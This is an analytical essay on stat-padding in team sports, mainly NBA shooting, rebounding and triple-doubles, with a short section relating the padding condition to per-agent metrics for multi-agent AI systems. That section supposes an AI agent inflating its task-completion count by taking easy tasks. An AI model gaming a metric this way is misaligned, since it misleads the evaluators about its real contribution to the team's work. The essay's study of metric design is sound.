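# Stat-padding in team sports and what it shows about individual metrics for AI agents

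## What stat-padding is and what would show it

Stat-padding in team sports means acting to improve one's own statistics in a way that does nothing for the team or harms it. For example, a player in the National Basketball Association (NBA), North America's main professional league, may get the ball far from the basket with about a second left in the quarter. He can throw it at the hoop and almost certainly miss, or he can dribble until the buzzer sounds and have no shot go on his record. Kevin Durant, then a star of the Oklahoma City Thunder, said in Daily Thunder's *To heave or not to heave?* that if he had made 8 of 19 shots that night, he would wait for the buzzer before throwing the ball.

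Before the 2025-26 season, missing a deep shot at the end of a quarter lowered an NBA player's field-goal percentage, the share of his shots that go in. The miss hardly hurt his team, and a lucky make was worth three points. Fox Sports' *NBA 'Heave Rule' Allows Deep End-of-Quarter Shots Without Hurting Percentages* puts the success rate for these shots in the last three seconds of the first three quarters at about 4 percent. A player who refused to shoot therefore gave up roughly 0.12 points on average, a small loss that brought his team no benefit.

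Field-goal percentage is an individual metric, a number credited to one member of a team. Winning the game is the team result, the thing the group exists to achieve. Write *m* for the individual metric and *G* for the team result. Compare an act with what the player would otherwise have done at that moment, and let Δm and ΔG be the differences the act makes. It is padding when

Δm > 0 and ΔG ≤ 0.

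Nobody knows beforehand whether a shot will go in, so both differences are averages over the possible outcomes. ΔG is also the player's counterfactual contribution, which is the team's result with his act minus its result if he had acted otherwise or been absent.

The inequality and the common definition in MDWiki's *Stat padding* both leave out motive. The definition covers any action that improves a player's statistics while doing little for the team. A player who takes a bad shot in good faith can satisfy the condition without caring about his numbers, though most people would call that poor judgment rather than stat-padding. Motive matters a good deal to anyone judging the player, but less to a league deciding what to count, because the player gets the same statistical credit either way.

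An individual metric is aligned if a member can raise it only by acts that also raise the team result, so no act can meet the padding condition. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) uses a stricter version for groups of computer programs. It calls a system "factored" when a change in one program's behavior raises that program's private score if and only if it raises the score of the whole system. The "only if" rules out padding, and the "if" adds that helpful acts always earn credit, a condition few sports statistics come close to meeting.

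Individual scores can add up to the team's score and still reward players for actions that don't help the team. A basketball team's rebounds (recoveries of missed shots) are the sum of its players' rebounds, but a player who takes an easy one from a teammate raises his own count without changing the team's total. Wolpert and Tumer also give a case in which everyone ends up worse off. Six drivers, split evenly over two highways, each have a travel cost of 83 units. When a road with a low travel cost opens between the highways, each driver takes the route that is best for himself given what the others do, and the cost rises to 92 for all six.

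The same problem comes up with groups of AI agents. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes a series of actions toward a goal. In a group, several agents share one task. For example, one might write code while another tests it. The team result is whether the task gets done, which gives little indication of which agent helped. Evaluators therefore want a metric for each agent, so that they can find the agent that broke something, drop one that only adds cost, or train each on its own work. Dividing responsibility for a team result among the members or their acts is called credit assignment. Giving every agent the team score would guarantee alignment, but Wolpert and Tumer point out that an agent in a large system then learns poorly, because the effect of its own acts gets lost among everyone else's. A count of tasks completed is easier to learn from,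 but an agent could raise it by taking the easy tasks. When a metric is aligned, a smarter learner also produces a better result for the whole, as *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains, but this isn't guaranteed without alignment.

### The rules a newcomer needs

In basketball, a made shot is worth two points, or three from long range, and a free throw, an unguarded shot that a team gets after certain fouls, is worth one. The box score is a table of each player's points, rebounds, assists (passes that lead directly to a made shot), steals and blocked shots. A player who reaches ten in three of those five columns has a triple-double. Ten is a milestone, a round number that earns extra credit. The average player falls well short of a triple-double. In the 718,536 player-games that Lusher, He and Fick (2018) collected for *Are professional basketball players reference-dependent?*,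 players averaged 9.9 points, 4.2 rebounds and 2.2 assists.

In a 2009 magazine article excerpted in Isegoria's *The No-Stats All-Star*, the writer Michael Lewis complained that basketball had measured what was easy to measure. He argued that to value a rebounder, one must know how likely the *team* is to get the ball when a miss comes into that player's area. A player who holds off an opponent so that a teammate can collect the ball gets no credit for it in the box score. Such help is a spillover, a member's effect on how well teammates perform, and most individual metrics leave it out.

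Baseball teams take turns batting, and each team bats until the fielding side has put three of its players out. A batter who hits the ball and reaches base safely has a hit. His batting average is his hits divided by his at-bats, which are roughly his turns that end in a hit or an out. A walk, in which the batter goes to first base after four bad pitches, does not count as an at-bat. Three hits in ten at-bats make an average of .300, the traditional mark of a good hitter. The manager can replace a batter with a pinch hitter or a player on base with a pinch runner, and the replaced player cannot return to the game. Managers also change pitchers during a game, and a relief pitcher who finishes a win while protecting a small lead may get credit for a save.

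In cricket, a batter stays in until the other side gets him out, and a hundred runs by one batter is called a century. In the longest matches, which last up to five days, the captain can declare, which ends his own side's batting. He may need to, because his team usually has to get the opponents out before time runs out to win rather than draw. A batter on 95 may then want a few more minutes to reach his century when the team would rather be bowling. In the shorter forms, each side gets a fixed number of balls, so a batter who slows down near his hundred uses up balls his team can't replace.

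### Padding and the things it resembles

Some players have high statistics because their team gave them the job that produces them. A tall center who stands near the basket collects many rebounds, and without him the other team would get more of them. This is honest specialization, because his rebound count and the team's results rise together. A player who left his opponent unguarded to get under the basket early could finish with the same number of rebounds. The box score isn't enough to distinguish the two players, because it doesn't show what would have happened if each had stood somewhere else.

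Nor does wanting the number turn an act into padding. Lusher and colleagues found that players made 86.2 percent of their free throws when they had 39 points and 80.9 percent when they had 40. Whatever the shooter had in mind, a made free throw is a point for his team. (The gap at 40 is the most striking one in the data and rests on a few hundred shots. Across the round numbers together, the improvement is under one percentage point.)

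Lewis thought conflict between a player's interests and his team's was peculiar to basketball. *Basketball, Moneyball* quotes the passage, in which Daryl Morey, who ran the Houston Rockets, says that nobody can cross home plate selfishly. That seems right about most of what a hitter does at the plate, but it is less right about his decision to stop hitting.

A hitter who stands at .300 with a few games left can sit them out. This adds nothing to his record, and if he really is a .300 hitter, it doesn't change his expected average either. But it raises his chance of finishing at .300 or better, and *m* has to include the credit for reaching that milestone for the condition to cover his case. How much the team loses depends on who bats instead and whether the games still matter. If they don't, the manager may want to try a younger player anyway, and then sitting out does the team no harm and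 may even help. Durant's extra dribble also protects a statistic, but nobody takes the shot in his place, so the team's loss is easier to see.

Often someone other than the player acts to pad the player's number. Scott and Birnbaum (2010), in *Do Motivated Players Have Higher Batting Averages?*, looked at late-season turns at bat in which a hit would lift the batter to .300 and after which he did not bat again that year. They judged that 50 of these seasons had ended early. In 13 cases the manager replaced the batter with a pinch runner at once, and in another 13 he used a pinch hitter for the batter's next turn. In the other 24 the batter sat out the remaining games, and the record does not show whose idea it was. A cricket captain does a similar favor when he delays his declaration so that a teammate can reach a hundred. The padding condition still applies when *m* belongs to one person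 and someone else acts, but it may then be a mistake to blame the player whose number it is.

### What counts as evidence

The most vivid evidence of stat-padding comes from players who confess to it. After a game in January 2016, Draymond Green of the Golden State Warriors said that he had been chasing a triple-double, that his team should have lost and that it was all his fault. He had finished with 10 points, 13 rebounds and 9 assists. His confession is very strong evidence of his motive, but on the harm to his team it is only one man's guess about one game. Interviews also depend on who will talk. *In the Age of Curry and Smarter Stats* (Jones, 2018) reports that the guard Tim Frazier admitted to deliberately shooting after the buzzer a couple of times, while other players did not want to name the guilty. Such accounts show that stat-padding happens, but not how often.

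Counting how often players finish with each total can help show how common stat-padding is. If players care about a milestone, their totals should pile up at or just above it and thin out just below, a pattern called bunching. Lusher and colleagues found that a player who already had 10 points and 10 assists was nearly twice as likely to finish with 10 rebounds as with 11. In baseball, Pope and Simonsohn reported in 2010 that hitters were almost four times as likely to end a season at .300 as at .299. *The New York Times* reported that hitters at .299 or .300 batted .463 in their final at-bat, and took this as a sign of unusual motivation.

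Scott and Birnbaum use a toy season to show what is wrong with that reading. Every batter has a 30 percent chance of a hit in each at-bat. The season lasts at most twelve at-bats, and anyone who finishes at .300 or better after at least ten gets a bonus. A batter with three hits in ten therefore stops, and everyone else goes on to twelve. Suppose we look only at final at-bats in which a hit would bring the batter to .300 or above. A batter who is two for nine and gets a hit is included because he stops there, but one who makes an out is left out because he keeps playing. This selection keeps the successes and drops many of the failures, so the batters seem to hit far above .300 although nobody has improved. Scott and Birnbaum calculate an average of .466, but they include some batters who should already have stopped at three for ten. Without those batters the average is about .67, so the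 distortion is even larger. In the real records from 1975 to 2008, the average in such at-bats was .491. It fell to .299 once they removed the seasons that had ended early.

The bunching of batting averages at .300 is real, and a good part of it comes from people stopping once they reach that mark. Something similar could be happening in basketball. Lusher and colleagues found that the bunching of point totals came mostly from games with a final margin of 15 points or more. They suggest that players turn to their own statistics once the result is settled, which would be harmless padding, with ΔG at about zero. But coaches would produce the same bunching if they took their stars out of lopsided games once they reached 30 points.

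Evidence from a player's pace near a milestone has a related weakness. Tymins (2017), in *Is Westbrook Stat-Stuffing?*, found that Russell Westbrook's rebounds came faster the closer he was to ten. But he only reaches nine rebounds in games where he is getting a lot of them, so some speeding-up would appear even if he ignored the count. The slowdown Tymins found after ten is harder to explain that way, though for rebounds it is only weakly significant. Tymins did not test whether these changes in pace hurt the team.

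A rule change that alters the metric but not the game is better evidence. In 2025-26 the NBA stopped counting missed long shots at the end of the first three quarters against players' individual statistics. The shots were worth as much to the team as before. James Kemper and Noah Liptack, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Incentives matter, installment #1637* (2026), found that players took 58 percent of such chances before the change and 94 percent after it. A before-and-after comparison can still mislead if something else changed at the same time, such as coaches starting to tell players to shoot. Kemper and Liptack checked for such league-wide shifts using the fourth quarter, which the rule did not affect. This check would miss the effect of coaches telling players to shoot only in the quarters the rule covered.

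According to the same abstract, reluctance to shoot was concentrated among efficient shooters and players in contract years, when their next salary was at stake. Some contracts tie pay to a specific statistic, and Lean Blog's *You Get What You Incentivize* (2017) discusses one such bonus, for Maurice Harkless of the Portland Trail Blazers. A link between a metric and pay gives players a motive to pad but does not show that anyone acted on it, and teams may pay for a statistic because it usually goes with winning. Padding also does not seem to require a direct payment. Lusher and colleagues note that round-number game totals do not determine NBA salaries, yet the totals still bunch at round numbers.

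A gap between a player's numbers and his team's results is also weaker evidence of padding than it looks, because it can have other causes. *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning* (2016) compared a standard box-score rating with an estimate of how much each player changed his team's chance of winning. Brook Lopez ranked ninth on the rating and Kyrie Irving twenty-ninth, but both had middling effects on winning. The paper suggests that their coaches may have played them at the wrong moments.

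A team's better record when a player gets a triple-double is weak evidence that he isn't padding, though his fans often cite it. An assist counts only if the teammate makes the shot, and many rebounds come from the other side's misses, so a night when his team shoots well and the opponents shoot badly makes both a triple-double and a win more likely. Suppose that in an 80-game season the team has 40 good nights, when it wins 75 percent of the time and he gets a triple-double in 60 percent of games, and 40 bad nights, when the figures are 35 percent and 20 percent. Even if the triple-double makes no difference to the result on either kind of night, the team will win 65 percent of the games in which he has one and 48 percent of the rest. If chasing it lowered the chance of winning by five percentage points in every game where he got one, the figures would be 60 percent and 48 percent, and his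 triple-doubles would still appear to help the team win.

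## Triple-doubles, rebounds and record scoring in the NBA

Players were getting triple-doubles long before anyone treated them as a milestone. Oscar Robertson had 41 in the 1961-62 season. According to Basketball Reference's *NBA & ABA Year-by-Year Leaders and Records for Triple-Doubles*, the NBA did not track the feat until 1979-80, when Magic Johnson made it popular, so Robertson can hardly have been chasing it. The site now lists a leader for every season since 1950-51, including these:

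| Season | Leader | Triple-doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1961-62 | Oscar Robertson | 41 |
| 1967-68 | Wilt Chamberlain | 31 |
| 1981-82 | Magic Johnson | 18 |
| 1991-92 | four players tied | 2 |
| 2007-08 | Jason Kidd | 13 |
| 2011-12 | Rajon Rondo | 6 |
| 2014-15 | Russell Westbrook | 11 |
| 2016-17 | Russell Westbrook | 42 |
| 2020-21 | Russell Westbrook | 38 |
| 2022-23 | Nikola Jokić | 29 |
| 2024-25 | Nikola Jokić | 34 |
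| 2025-26 | Nikola Jokić | 34 |

One unusual player can change triple-double totals a lot. In *Analyzing the True Value of the Triple Double in the Modern NBA*, Guo and Sohn (2022) found that the league averaged 36 triple-doubles a season over the fourteen seasons before 2015-16 and 112 a season over the next seven. Teams' style of play also changed, with three-point attempts rising from just under 20 a game to 30.9 and points, rebounds and assists per game all increasing.

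A modest rise in those averages can greatly increase the number of triple-doubles. Suppose a player always scores ten points, and his rebounds and assists each average seven a game and vary independently (as Poisson counts, the usual model for events that come at a steady rate). He will reach ten rebounds in about 17 percent of games, and ten assists equally often. He will reach both in just under 3 percent, or about twice in an 82-game season. If both averages rise to eight, he will reach both in 8 percent of games, or six or seven times a season. Real rebounds and assists aren't independent, and this example doesn't estimate what happened in the league, but it shows that triple-doubles could roughly triple without any player aiming for them.

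Some of the leaders are also so far above ten that they have little need to chase it. Jokić, the Denver Nuggets' center, led the league in both rebounds (13 a game) and assists (10.8) in 2025-26, and theScore's *Jokic 2nd player to average triple-double in back-to-back seasons* reports that Denver scored 13.5 more points per 100 possessions with him on the floor. (That figure compares him with his substitutes, so it flatters any star with a weak bench.)

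The total number of triple-doubles can't tell us whether players also chase them more than they used to. Lusher and colleagues found that players' point totals bunched at round numbers almost entirely in the 2000–2015 seasons, with little bunching in 1986–1999. That is consistent with players caring more about round numbers than they used to, but the data end just before triple-doubles took off.

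### Rebounds a teammate would have had

Rebounds are the easiest of the three usual triple-double statistics to take from a teammate. NBA Math describes an uncontested rebound as one with no opponent within a wingspan of the ball. Most defensive rebounds, which a team collects from the other side's misses, are uncontested. The Ringer (2021) reports that only 24 percent are contested and quotes Daniel Myers, who created a well-known player rating from box-score numbers, calling defensive rebounds "noisy to the point of being very nearly useless."

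In a made-up game, the opponents miss 44 shots and the team rebounds 33 of them, 8 of those contested. The center gets 10, the guard 5 and everyone else 18. If the guard runs in for three uncontested rebounds that the center would otherwise have picked up, the guard finishes with 8 and the center with 7, but the team still has 33. In the notation of the padding condition, Δm is 3 and ΔG is 0.

The team can also end up worse off. To get under the basket in time, the guard may have to leave the player he is defending. If that player takes two three-point shots and his chance of making each one rises from 35 to 40 percent, the opponents gain 2 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.3 points on average. For the team to break even, each of the three rebounds would have to be worth 0.1 points more in the guard's hands than in the center's.

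In *Do players "steal" rebounding opportunities from teammates?* (Sabermetric Research, 2011), Birnbaum estimated how much of this substitution occurs. For every team in the 2008-09 season, he compared the rebounds of its centers with those of their teammates. Each extra rebound by the centers was associated with 0.61 fewer by their teammates, which suggests that opponents would have got the other 0.39. For point guards, who usually bring the ball up the court, the loss to teammates was 0.96, so almost none of their extra rebounds would have gone to opponents. Across all positions, the loss to teammates was about two thirds. He also found that rebounds per game varied less between whole teams (a standard deviation of 1.43) than between their centers alone (1.63), which would be very odd if a center's rebounds simply added to his team's total.

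The data cover only one season and thirty teams, and the pattern could have another cause. A team with a great rebounder at center may not pay for rebounding at other positions. Birnbaum thought the effect was too strong for that to explain it, and he noted that opponents' missed shots create a bias in the other direction. When opponents miss a lot, all of a team's players tend to get more rebounds, which hides some of the substitution. The effect seems to be smaller for offensive rebounds, which a team takes off its own misses. RotoWire quotes Birnbaum's later guess that perhaps 70 percent of defensive rebounds and 50 percent of offensive ones come out of a teammate's total. A forecasting model in FanSided (2015) also has diminishing returns that are stronger on defense.

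An average like this can't tell the player who wins the ball from the one who takes it off a teammate. Kiriazis, Genest and Leblanc (2024), in *A Bayesian two-stage framework for lineup-independent assessment of individual rebounding ability*, separate the two by splitting a player's chance of a rebound into two factors:

P(player gets it) = P(his team gets it) × P(player gets it, given that his team does).

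A player who boxes out, which means keeping his body between an opponent and the ball, raises the first factor. If a teammate then collects the ball, the player's share of the second factor falls. A player who abandons his opponent for a better position does the reverse. Kiriazis and colleagues estimated both abilities from who was on the court for each missed shot in 2020-21. For the first, they gave every player a number β and modeled the chance *q* that the defending team gets the rebound as

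log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = α + (sum of the five defenders' β) − (sum of the five attackers' β).

In one example, the Minnesota Timberwolves replace Jarred Vanderbilt with Rudy Gobert. Vanderbilt had been collecting 21.1 percent of the available defensive rebounds and Gobert, on another team, 28.8 percent. The model predicts that the swap raises Minnesota's share from 72.8 to 75.9 percent, a gain of 3.1 points. It also predicts an individual share of 25.7 percent for Gobert in that lineup, compared with about 20.1 percent for Vanderbilt. Gobert's share is 5.6 points higher than Vanderbilt's, which is 2.5 points more than the team gains, and nearly all of that difference is rebounds his teammates would otherwise have collected.

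That is less substitution than Birnbaum found for centers, but the method may understate it. Kiriazis and colleagues started each player's β at his individual rebounding rate, then adjusted it to fit the data. With limited data, the estimates keep some of that starting assumption. They still moved a good deal. By these estimates, individual defensive rebounds overrate ball-handling guards, including Westbrook, and underrate Steven Adams, who played center beside him for years in Oklahoma City.

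An uncontested rebound still has some value. Somebody has to pick the ball up, and a player may be alone with it because he ran hard to get there. Seth Partnow estimated that an uncontested defensive rebound is worth about half as much as other rebounds, based on what FanSided's *Deep Dives* (2016) calls "some quick regression analysis."

### Westbrook's rebounds

Westbrook, the Thunder's point guard, averaged 31.6 points, 10.7 rebounds and 10.4 assists in 2016-17, the season after Kevin Durant left the team. No one had averaged a triple-double since Robertson. Westbrook had already averaged 23.5 points and 10.4 assists the year before, so only his rebounding, up from 7.8 a game, was a surprise.

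FanSided's *Westbrook's triple-doubles, stat padding and team strategy* (2016) found that most of Westbrook's improvement in rebounding came from uncontested defensive rebounds. In the first weeks of the 2016–17 season, he was getting a league-leading 7.7 of these a game, three more than in the previous three seasons. Durant's departure explains little of the increase, because in the two seasons before it Westbrook had collected 11 percent of available rebounds with Durant on the court and 12 percent without him.

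Westbrook's teammates seem to have deliberately helped him get rebounds. Complex complained that he collected opponents' missed free throws while Adams and two others blocked everyone else from the basket. In April 2018, he went into a game against Memphis averaging 9.9 rebounds. His sixteenth rebound, in the third quarter, secured a triple-double average for a second season, according to theScore's *Westbrook clinches triple-double average for 2nd straight season*. Sixteen was almost exactly what he needed, and although this is only one game, someone had probably calculated the number.

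Supporters of the Thunder reasonably replied that a guard who rebounds can more quickly start a fast break, an attack that reaches the other basket before the defense is set. A center who gets the rebound must first pass to the guard, whereas Westbrook could run with the ball immediately. The Thunder needed such chances because their ordinary offense was mediocre, and they spent 17 percent of their possessions in transition, the highest share in the league. FanSided also found that with Westbrook on the floor, the team shot better and slightly sooner after his defensive rebounds than after a teammate's.

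That comparison covers only a few weeks and leaves out turnovers and free throws. It also doesn't separate contested from uncontested rebounds. Westbrook's were mostly uncontested, while more of his teammates' were contested, and it is harder for any player to start a fast break after a contested rebound. A better comparison would be between the uncontested rebounds Westbrook took and those he left to Adams.

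The arrangement also left shooters open. The Hoya, a student newspaper, argued that Westbrook often left his man to get in position for a rebound, and reported that only two players, both centers, had contested fewer three-point shots. It also reported that the Thunder had the best rebounding percentage in the league, so the arrangement probably didn't reduce the team's rebounds. The shooting figures and the count of contested shots don't show whether the fast breaks were worth more than the open threes, which is the 0.1-point question from the made-up game. I don't think the record establishes whether this was padding, but it is fairly clear that 10.7 rebounds a game overstated how much Westbrook added to his team's rebounding.

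Tymins's timing data for that season provide stronger evidence on assists than on rebounds. After his tenth assist, Westbrook took 1.7 minutes longer to get the next one than the earlier trend predicted, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. But some of that slowdown could again come from coaches resting their stars in lopsided games.

### Who writes down the tenth rebound

Among players with at least ten points and ten assists, Lusher and colleagues found more games with 10 rebounds than with 9. The most common rebound total for all players is 4, and each higher total is normally rarer than the one below it, so the excess at 10 needs an explanation. A player may have gone after the last rebound, his coach may have left him in to get it, or the scorekeeper may have given it to him.

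NBA scorekeepers work for the home team. In *Statistical Anomalies Associated with NBA Scorekeepers*, Diemer, Kim and Kneavel tested claims by an anonymous former scorekeeper that he and others had inflated players' numbers. They studied each team's top two rebounders in every season from 2000 to 2018 and concluded that home scorekeepers push players who are close to ten rebounds into double figures. Temple University's *Are NBA scorekeepers stuffing the box scores?* (2020) gives the example of Tristan Thompson of the Cleveland Cavaliers, who averaged 11.6 rebounds at home in 2018-19 and 8.8 on the road.

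Players may also just rebound better at home. In college basketball, *Home Sweet Home* (2019) found a home advantage of 15.1 percent for assists and 18.8 percent for blocked shots, compared with 0.9 to 7.9 percent for the other statistics. Scorekeepers have the most discretion over assists and blocks, so favoritism is a likely cause there. The case for favoritism is weaker for rebounds, where scorekeepers have less discretion.

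To credit an assist, a scorekeeper must judge that the pass "contributed directly" to the basket. *Adjusting for Scorekeeper Bias in NBA Box Scores* (van Bommel and Bornn, 2016) studies these judgments using data from cameras that record every player's position 25 times a second. The data include 82,493 passes from 2015-16 after which the receiver scored within seven seconds. Scorekeepers recorded about two thirds of them as assists. The paper's model predicts whether a pass was recorded as an assist from details such as how long the shooter held the ball and how close the nearest defender was. It then estimates how generous each scorekeeper is to both teams and, separately, how much he favors the home team.

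Some scorekeepers, including Utah's, were biased against their own team. Whether a pass counted as an assist depended mostly on the play itself, and knowing the scorekeeper only cut the model's error rate from 7.0 to 6.6 percent. But small differences add up over a season. theScore's *How much does scorekeeper bias affect NBA box scores?* lists Chris Paul of the Los Angeles Clippers as having gained about 35 assists and Gordon Hayward of Utah as having lost 28. Thirty-five assists over 82 games is less than half an assist a game, but that is enough to occasionally turn nine assists into ten. Van Bommel told theScore that he had no evidence the bias was intentional.

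At least one scorekeeper inflated a player's total on purpose. In 1997 a scorekeeper in Vancouver gave Nick Van Exel of the visiting Los Angeles Lakers 23 assists to protest how inaccurate the statistics were. Nobody noticed, and the total stood. Inaccurate scorekeeping is also a reason to treat older numbers with some caution. *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (2026), which reconstructs games from 1984 to 1996 from video, reports that box scores were systematically wrong in particular directions. It advises care with the assist totals of playmakers from the 1960s, the decade of Robertson's 41 triple-doubles.

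There is still no sound test of whether players chase the tenth rebound or assist. Lusher and colleagues ran their formal tests for bunching on points, not on rebounds or assists, and took their rebound counts from the official box score. A better test would count rebounds from tracking data, look at close games, and compare how a player behaves at nine rebounds or assists with how he behaves at eight or ten while the same teammates are on the court.

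### Rescinded rebounds and new counts

Some attempts to get a tenth rebound are obvious without statistics. In 2003, Ricky Davis of Cleveland needed one more rebound to reach ten, with his team leading Utah by 25 points and six seconds left. He shot at his own basket to collect the miss. A Utah player fouled him, and the scorekeepers did not credit him with a rebound.

In March 2023, Giannis Antetokounmpo of the Milwaukee Bucks was one rebound short of a triple-double with his team about to beat Washington. He stopped near the basket, tossed the ball lightly against the bottom of the rim and caught it. The scorekeepers counted this as a rebound. After the game he said he "kind of stole one," according to Fox Sports' *Giannis loses triple-double amid stat padding talk*. The league reviewed the play the following Monday and took the rebound away, which left him with 23 points, 13 assists and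 9 rebounds. It also took a triple-double from Westbrook after deciding that a scorekeeper had wrongly credited him with a rebound.

Reviews of this kind can catch a rebound that followed no real shot or was credited to the wrong player. They can't address the case of the guard in the made-up game, who really did collect three missed shots. That requires a different statistic. The league's tracking data now include box-outs, uncontested defensive rebounds and rebound chances, all of which Kiriazis and colleagues used to sort players by style. Counting box-outs gives some credit to a player like Adams. However, the ordinary rebound count hasn't changed, and the triple-double still depends on it.

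No one has fixed the scorekeeping either. Diemer wanted the league, rather than the teams, to hire the scorekeepers. Van Bommel also suggested making scorekeepers independent of the teams, or adopting a firmer definition of an assist. He said he never heard from the league.

### Green's missing assist and Adebayo's 83 points

Draymond Green admitted chasing a triple-double against the Philadelphia 76ers in January 2016, when he fell one assist short. Golden State had a big lead in the third quarter, and Complex quotes him as saying that the team then started losing the ball because of "my selfish unselfishness." A player who wants an assist has to pass, even when he should shoot or when a defender is in the way. A bad pass gives the ball to the opponent, which makes it more harmful than taking a rebound from a teammate.

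Ten years later, an entire team helped pad one player's statistics. On March 10, 2026, Bam Adebayo of the Miami Heat scored 83 points against the Washington Wizards, the second-highest total in NBA history after Wilt Chamberlain's 100. His previous best was 41. He took 43 shots from the field, including 22 three-pointers, and set records for free throws made (36) and attempted (43). Miami won 150–129.

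There was little to object to in Adebayo's scoring for most of the game. He had 31 points after one quarter, 43 at halftime and 62 after three quarters. His shooting from the field was only about average for the league (theScore, 2026), with 47 points from 43 shots. But he scored another 36 points from free throws, so giving him the ball was a good way to score. Several of Miami's other leading players were also out with injuries.

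With 2:56 left in the game, Miami led by 25 and Adebayo had 77 points, four short of Kobe Bryant's 81. The referees called an offensive foul on him, and his coach, Erik Spoelstra, formally challenged the call but lost. With 1:40 left and a 27-point lead, the Heat committed the first of four deliberate fouls on Washington's players to get the ball back. The Wizards put as many as four men on Adebayo and fouled his teammates to keep the ball away from him. One teammate, Keshad Johnson, deliberately missed a free throw so that Adebayo might rebound it and score. Adebayo left the game with 1:08 remaining.

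The fouling fits the padding condition about as well as anything in basketball. It gave Washington free throws and stopped a clock that was running in Miami's favor. Miami was already almost certain to win, and the fouling barely changed that, though the lead shrank by six points between the start of the fouling and the end of the game. The fouling lasted only about half a minute and can have produced at most six of the 83 points, but those points took him past Bryant.

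Brian Keefe, the Wizards' coach, said that the fourth quarter became "not a real basketball game." Joseph Casciaro, writing for theScore, did not object to Miami leaving Adebayo in or passing to him every time, and mostly blamed Washington for assembling such a weak team on purpose, but he thought the fouling diminished the record. Others noted that Chamberlain's teammates had also fouled to get him the ball in 1962. Bryant's coach, Phil Jackson, kept him in until he passed 80, according to Michigan Public's *Bam Adebayo's 83-point night was one to remember* (2026).

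"I apologize to absolutely no one," Spoelstra said two days later, in Newsday (2026). Adebayo asked who would take himself out with 70 points and nine minutes left, and the coaches of Denver and the Clippers said they had no problem with it. Spoelstra also argued that fans want to see such nights, so whether the fouls were padding depends on what a team is for. If the Heat exist only to win games, those four fouls were padding, even though the whole bench wanted them, but they may have helped if the team also exists to give a home crowd something to remember.

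## Shooting percentage and the shots NBA players would not take

Adebayo's teammates had to do something odd to raise his point total, but a player can often protect his field-goal percentage just by turning down shots he will probably miss. Every miss lowers his percentage, while his points, rebounds and assists can't go down during a game. The clearest example of such a shot is the heave, the long end-of-quarter attempt that Durant spoke of holding until after the buzzer.

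Turning down a bad shot is usually good for the team because a teammate may find a better one, but with a second left in the quarter, there isn't time to find one.

### Why good shooters held the ball

Since 2013-14, NBA players have made 239 of the 6,413 shots they took from beyond half court, according to the sports site DNVR. That is 3.7 percent, so each shot was worth 0.037 × 3, or about 0.11 points, to the shooter's team. (The true value is slightly higher, since a defender who fouls the shooter gives him three free throws.)

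The shooter's own record looked different. Suppose he has made a share *p* of his *n* shots so far and takes one more, which has a chance *q* of going in. Before 2025-26, his percentage changed on average by

(*q* − *p*) / (*n* + 1).

This is negative whenever the shot is worse than his usual one. The team has no other use for the last second, so it gains whenever *q* is above zero. A heave is far worse than a player's usual shot but might go in, so his interests conflict with the team's.

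If a player has made 160 of 400 shots, each heave lowers his shooting percentage by about 0.09 percentage points. Ten heaves would lower it from 40.0 to 39.1 percent on average and add 1.1 points to his team's scoring over the whole season. He would have to make four of the ten to stay at 40 percent, and about two thirds of the time he would miss them all. By the same formula, a heave lowers a better shooter's percentage more. The drop is nearly twice as large for a 50 percent shooter as for a 30 percent shooter with the same number of attempts.

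Some of the league's biggest stars almost never took these shots. Yardbarker's *New NBA 'heave' rule rewards stars who don't pad stats* (2025) counts six heaves by LeBron James in the 14 years from 2010-11, when he took 17,695 shots. Durant took nine in 17 seasons, including one in each of the two seasons when he led the league in shots. Westbrook took 16 in 17 seasons. But Stephen Curry of Golden State took 110 and made six.

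Career counts like these don't show how many chances each player had. Garrett Temple, a forward for the Toronto Raptors, told DNVR that he always shot his heaves and that it made him angry when teammates didn't, but the records show only five in his 16 seasons. He may be misremembering, or he may rarely have had the ball at the right moment. A lack of chances can't explain the counts for James or Durant, who had the ball as much as almost anyone.

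A player could hide his refusal to shoot by throwing the ball just after the buzzer. James and Dwyane Wade used to joke about doing this as teammates in Miami, according to Yardbarker (2025). In 2012-13 James took no heaves and Wade took two. James Jones, a teammate who now runs the league's basketball operations, told NBA.com that everyone understood what was happening: "I know what you're doing, but I can't blame you."

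Contract bonuses could make a single miss much more expensive. In 2016-17, Maurice Harkless was due $500,000 if he made at least 35 percent of his three-pointers. With three games left he had made 68 of 194, or 35.05 percent. One more miss would have put him at 34.87 percent, and he took no three-pointers in those three games. A heave counted as a three-point attempt, so taking one would have had about a 96 percent chance of dropping him below 35 percent, and would have gained Portland only 0.11 points on average. After a miss, he could have climbed back above 35 percent by making his next three-pointer, but he might have missed that too.

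Harkless may not have been thinking about the bonus. Mark Graban, who charted his season for Lean Blog, found that he had already been taking fewer three-pointers for some weeks, so a few games without any could be chance. Portland had also secured a playoff place by then. And when a player passes up an ordinary three-pointer, his team still has the ball, so the harm to Portland is much less clear than with a heave.

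Players without a known bonus watch these thresholds too. Ochai Agbaji of the Raptors went into his last game of 2024-25 making 40 percent of his three-pointers, missed six of eight, and finished at 39.9. He hadn't taken a heave all season. He told DNVR that under the new rule, a player no longer has to feel that he wasted a shot.

### The 2025-26 rule

The NBA dealt with the problem by recording the miss for the team instead of the player. CBS Sports' *NBA to count missed end-of-quarter heaves as team field goals* (2025) lists the conditions. The player must shoot in the last three seconds of one of the first three quarters, from beyond the outer edge of the center circle, about 36 feet from the basket and six feet short of half court. The play must also start in the backcourt, the half his team defends. He still gets credit if he makes the shot.

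A miss now leaves the player's percentage where it was and a make raises it, so the average change from one heave becomes

*q*(1 − *p*) / (*n* + 1),

which is always positive. Ten heaves would take the 160-for-400 shooter from 40.0 to about 40.06 percent. That is a negligible reward, but it is on the same side as the team's interest. The team's own percentage still falls, although a team takes more than 7,000 shots in a season and one miss barely shows.

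The NBA tried the rule in two lesser competitions before adopting it. The G League, the NBA's development league, used a version in 2024-25 with conditions only on time and distance, according to Bleacher Report's *NBA G League Reveals Rule Changes for 2024-25* (2024). In July 2025 the NBA tried the version with all three conditions in its Summer League, where teams mostly field rookies and other young players. The NBA's board of governors approved it that September, according to AP's *NBA revises 'heave rule' stats for deep end-of-quarter shots* (2025).

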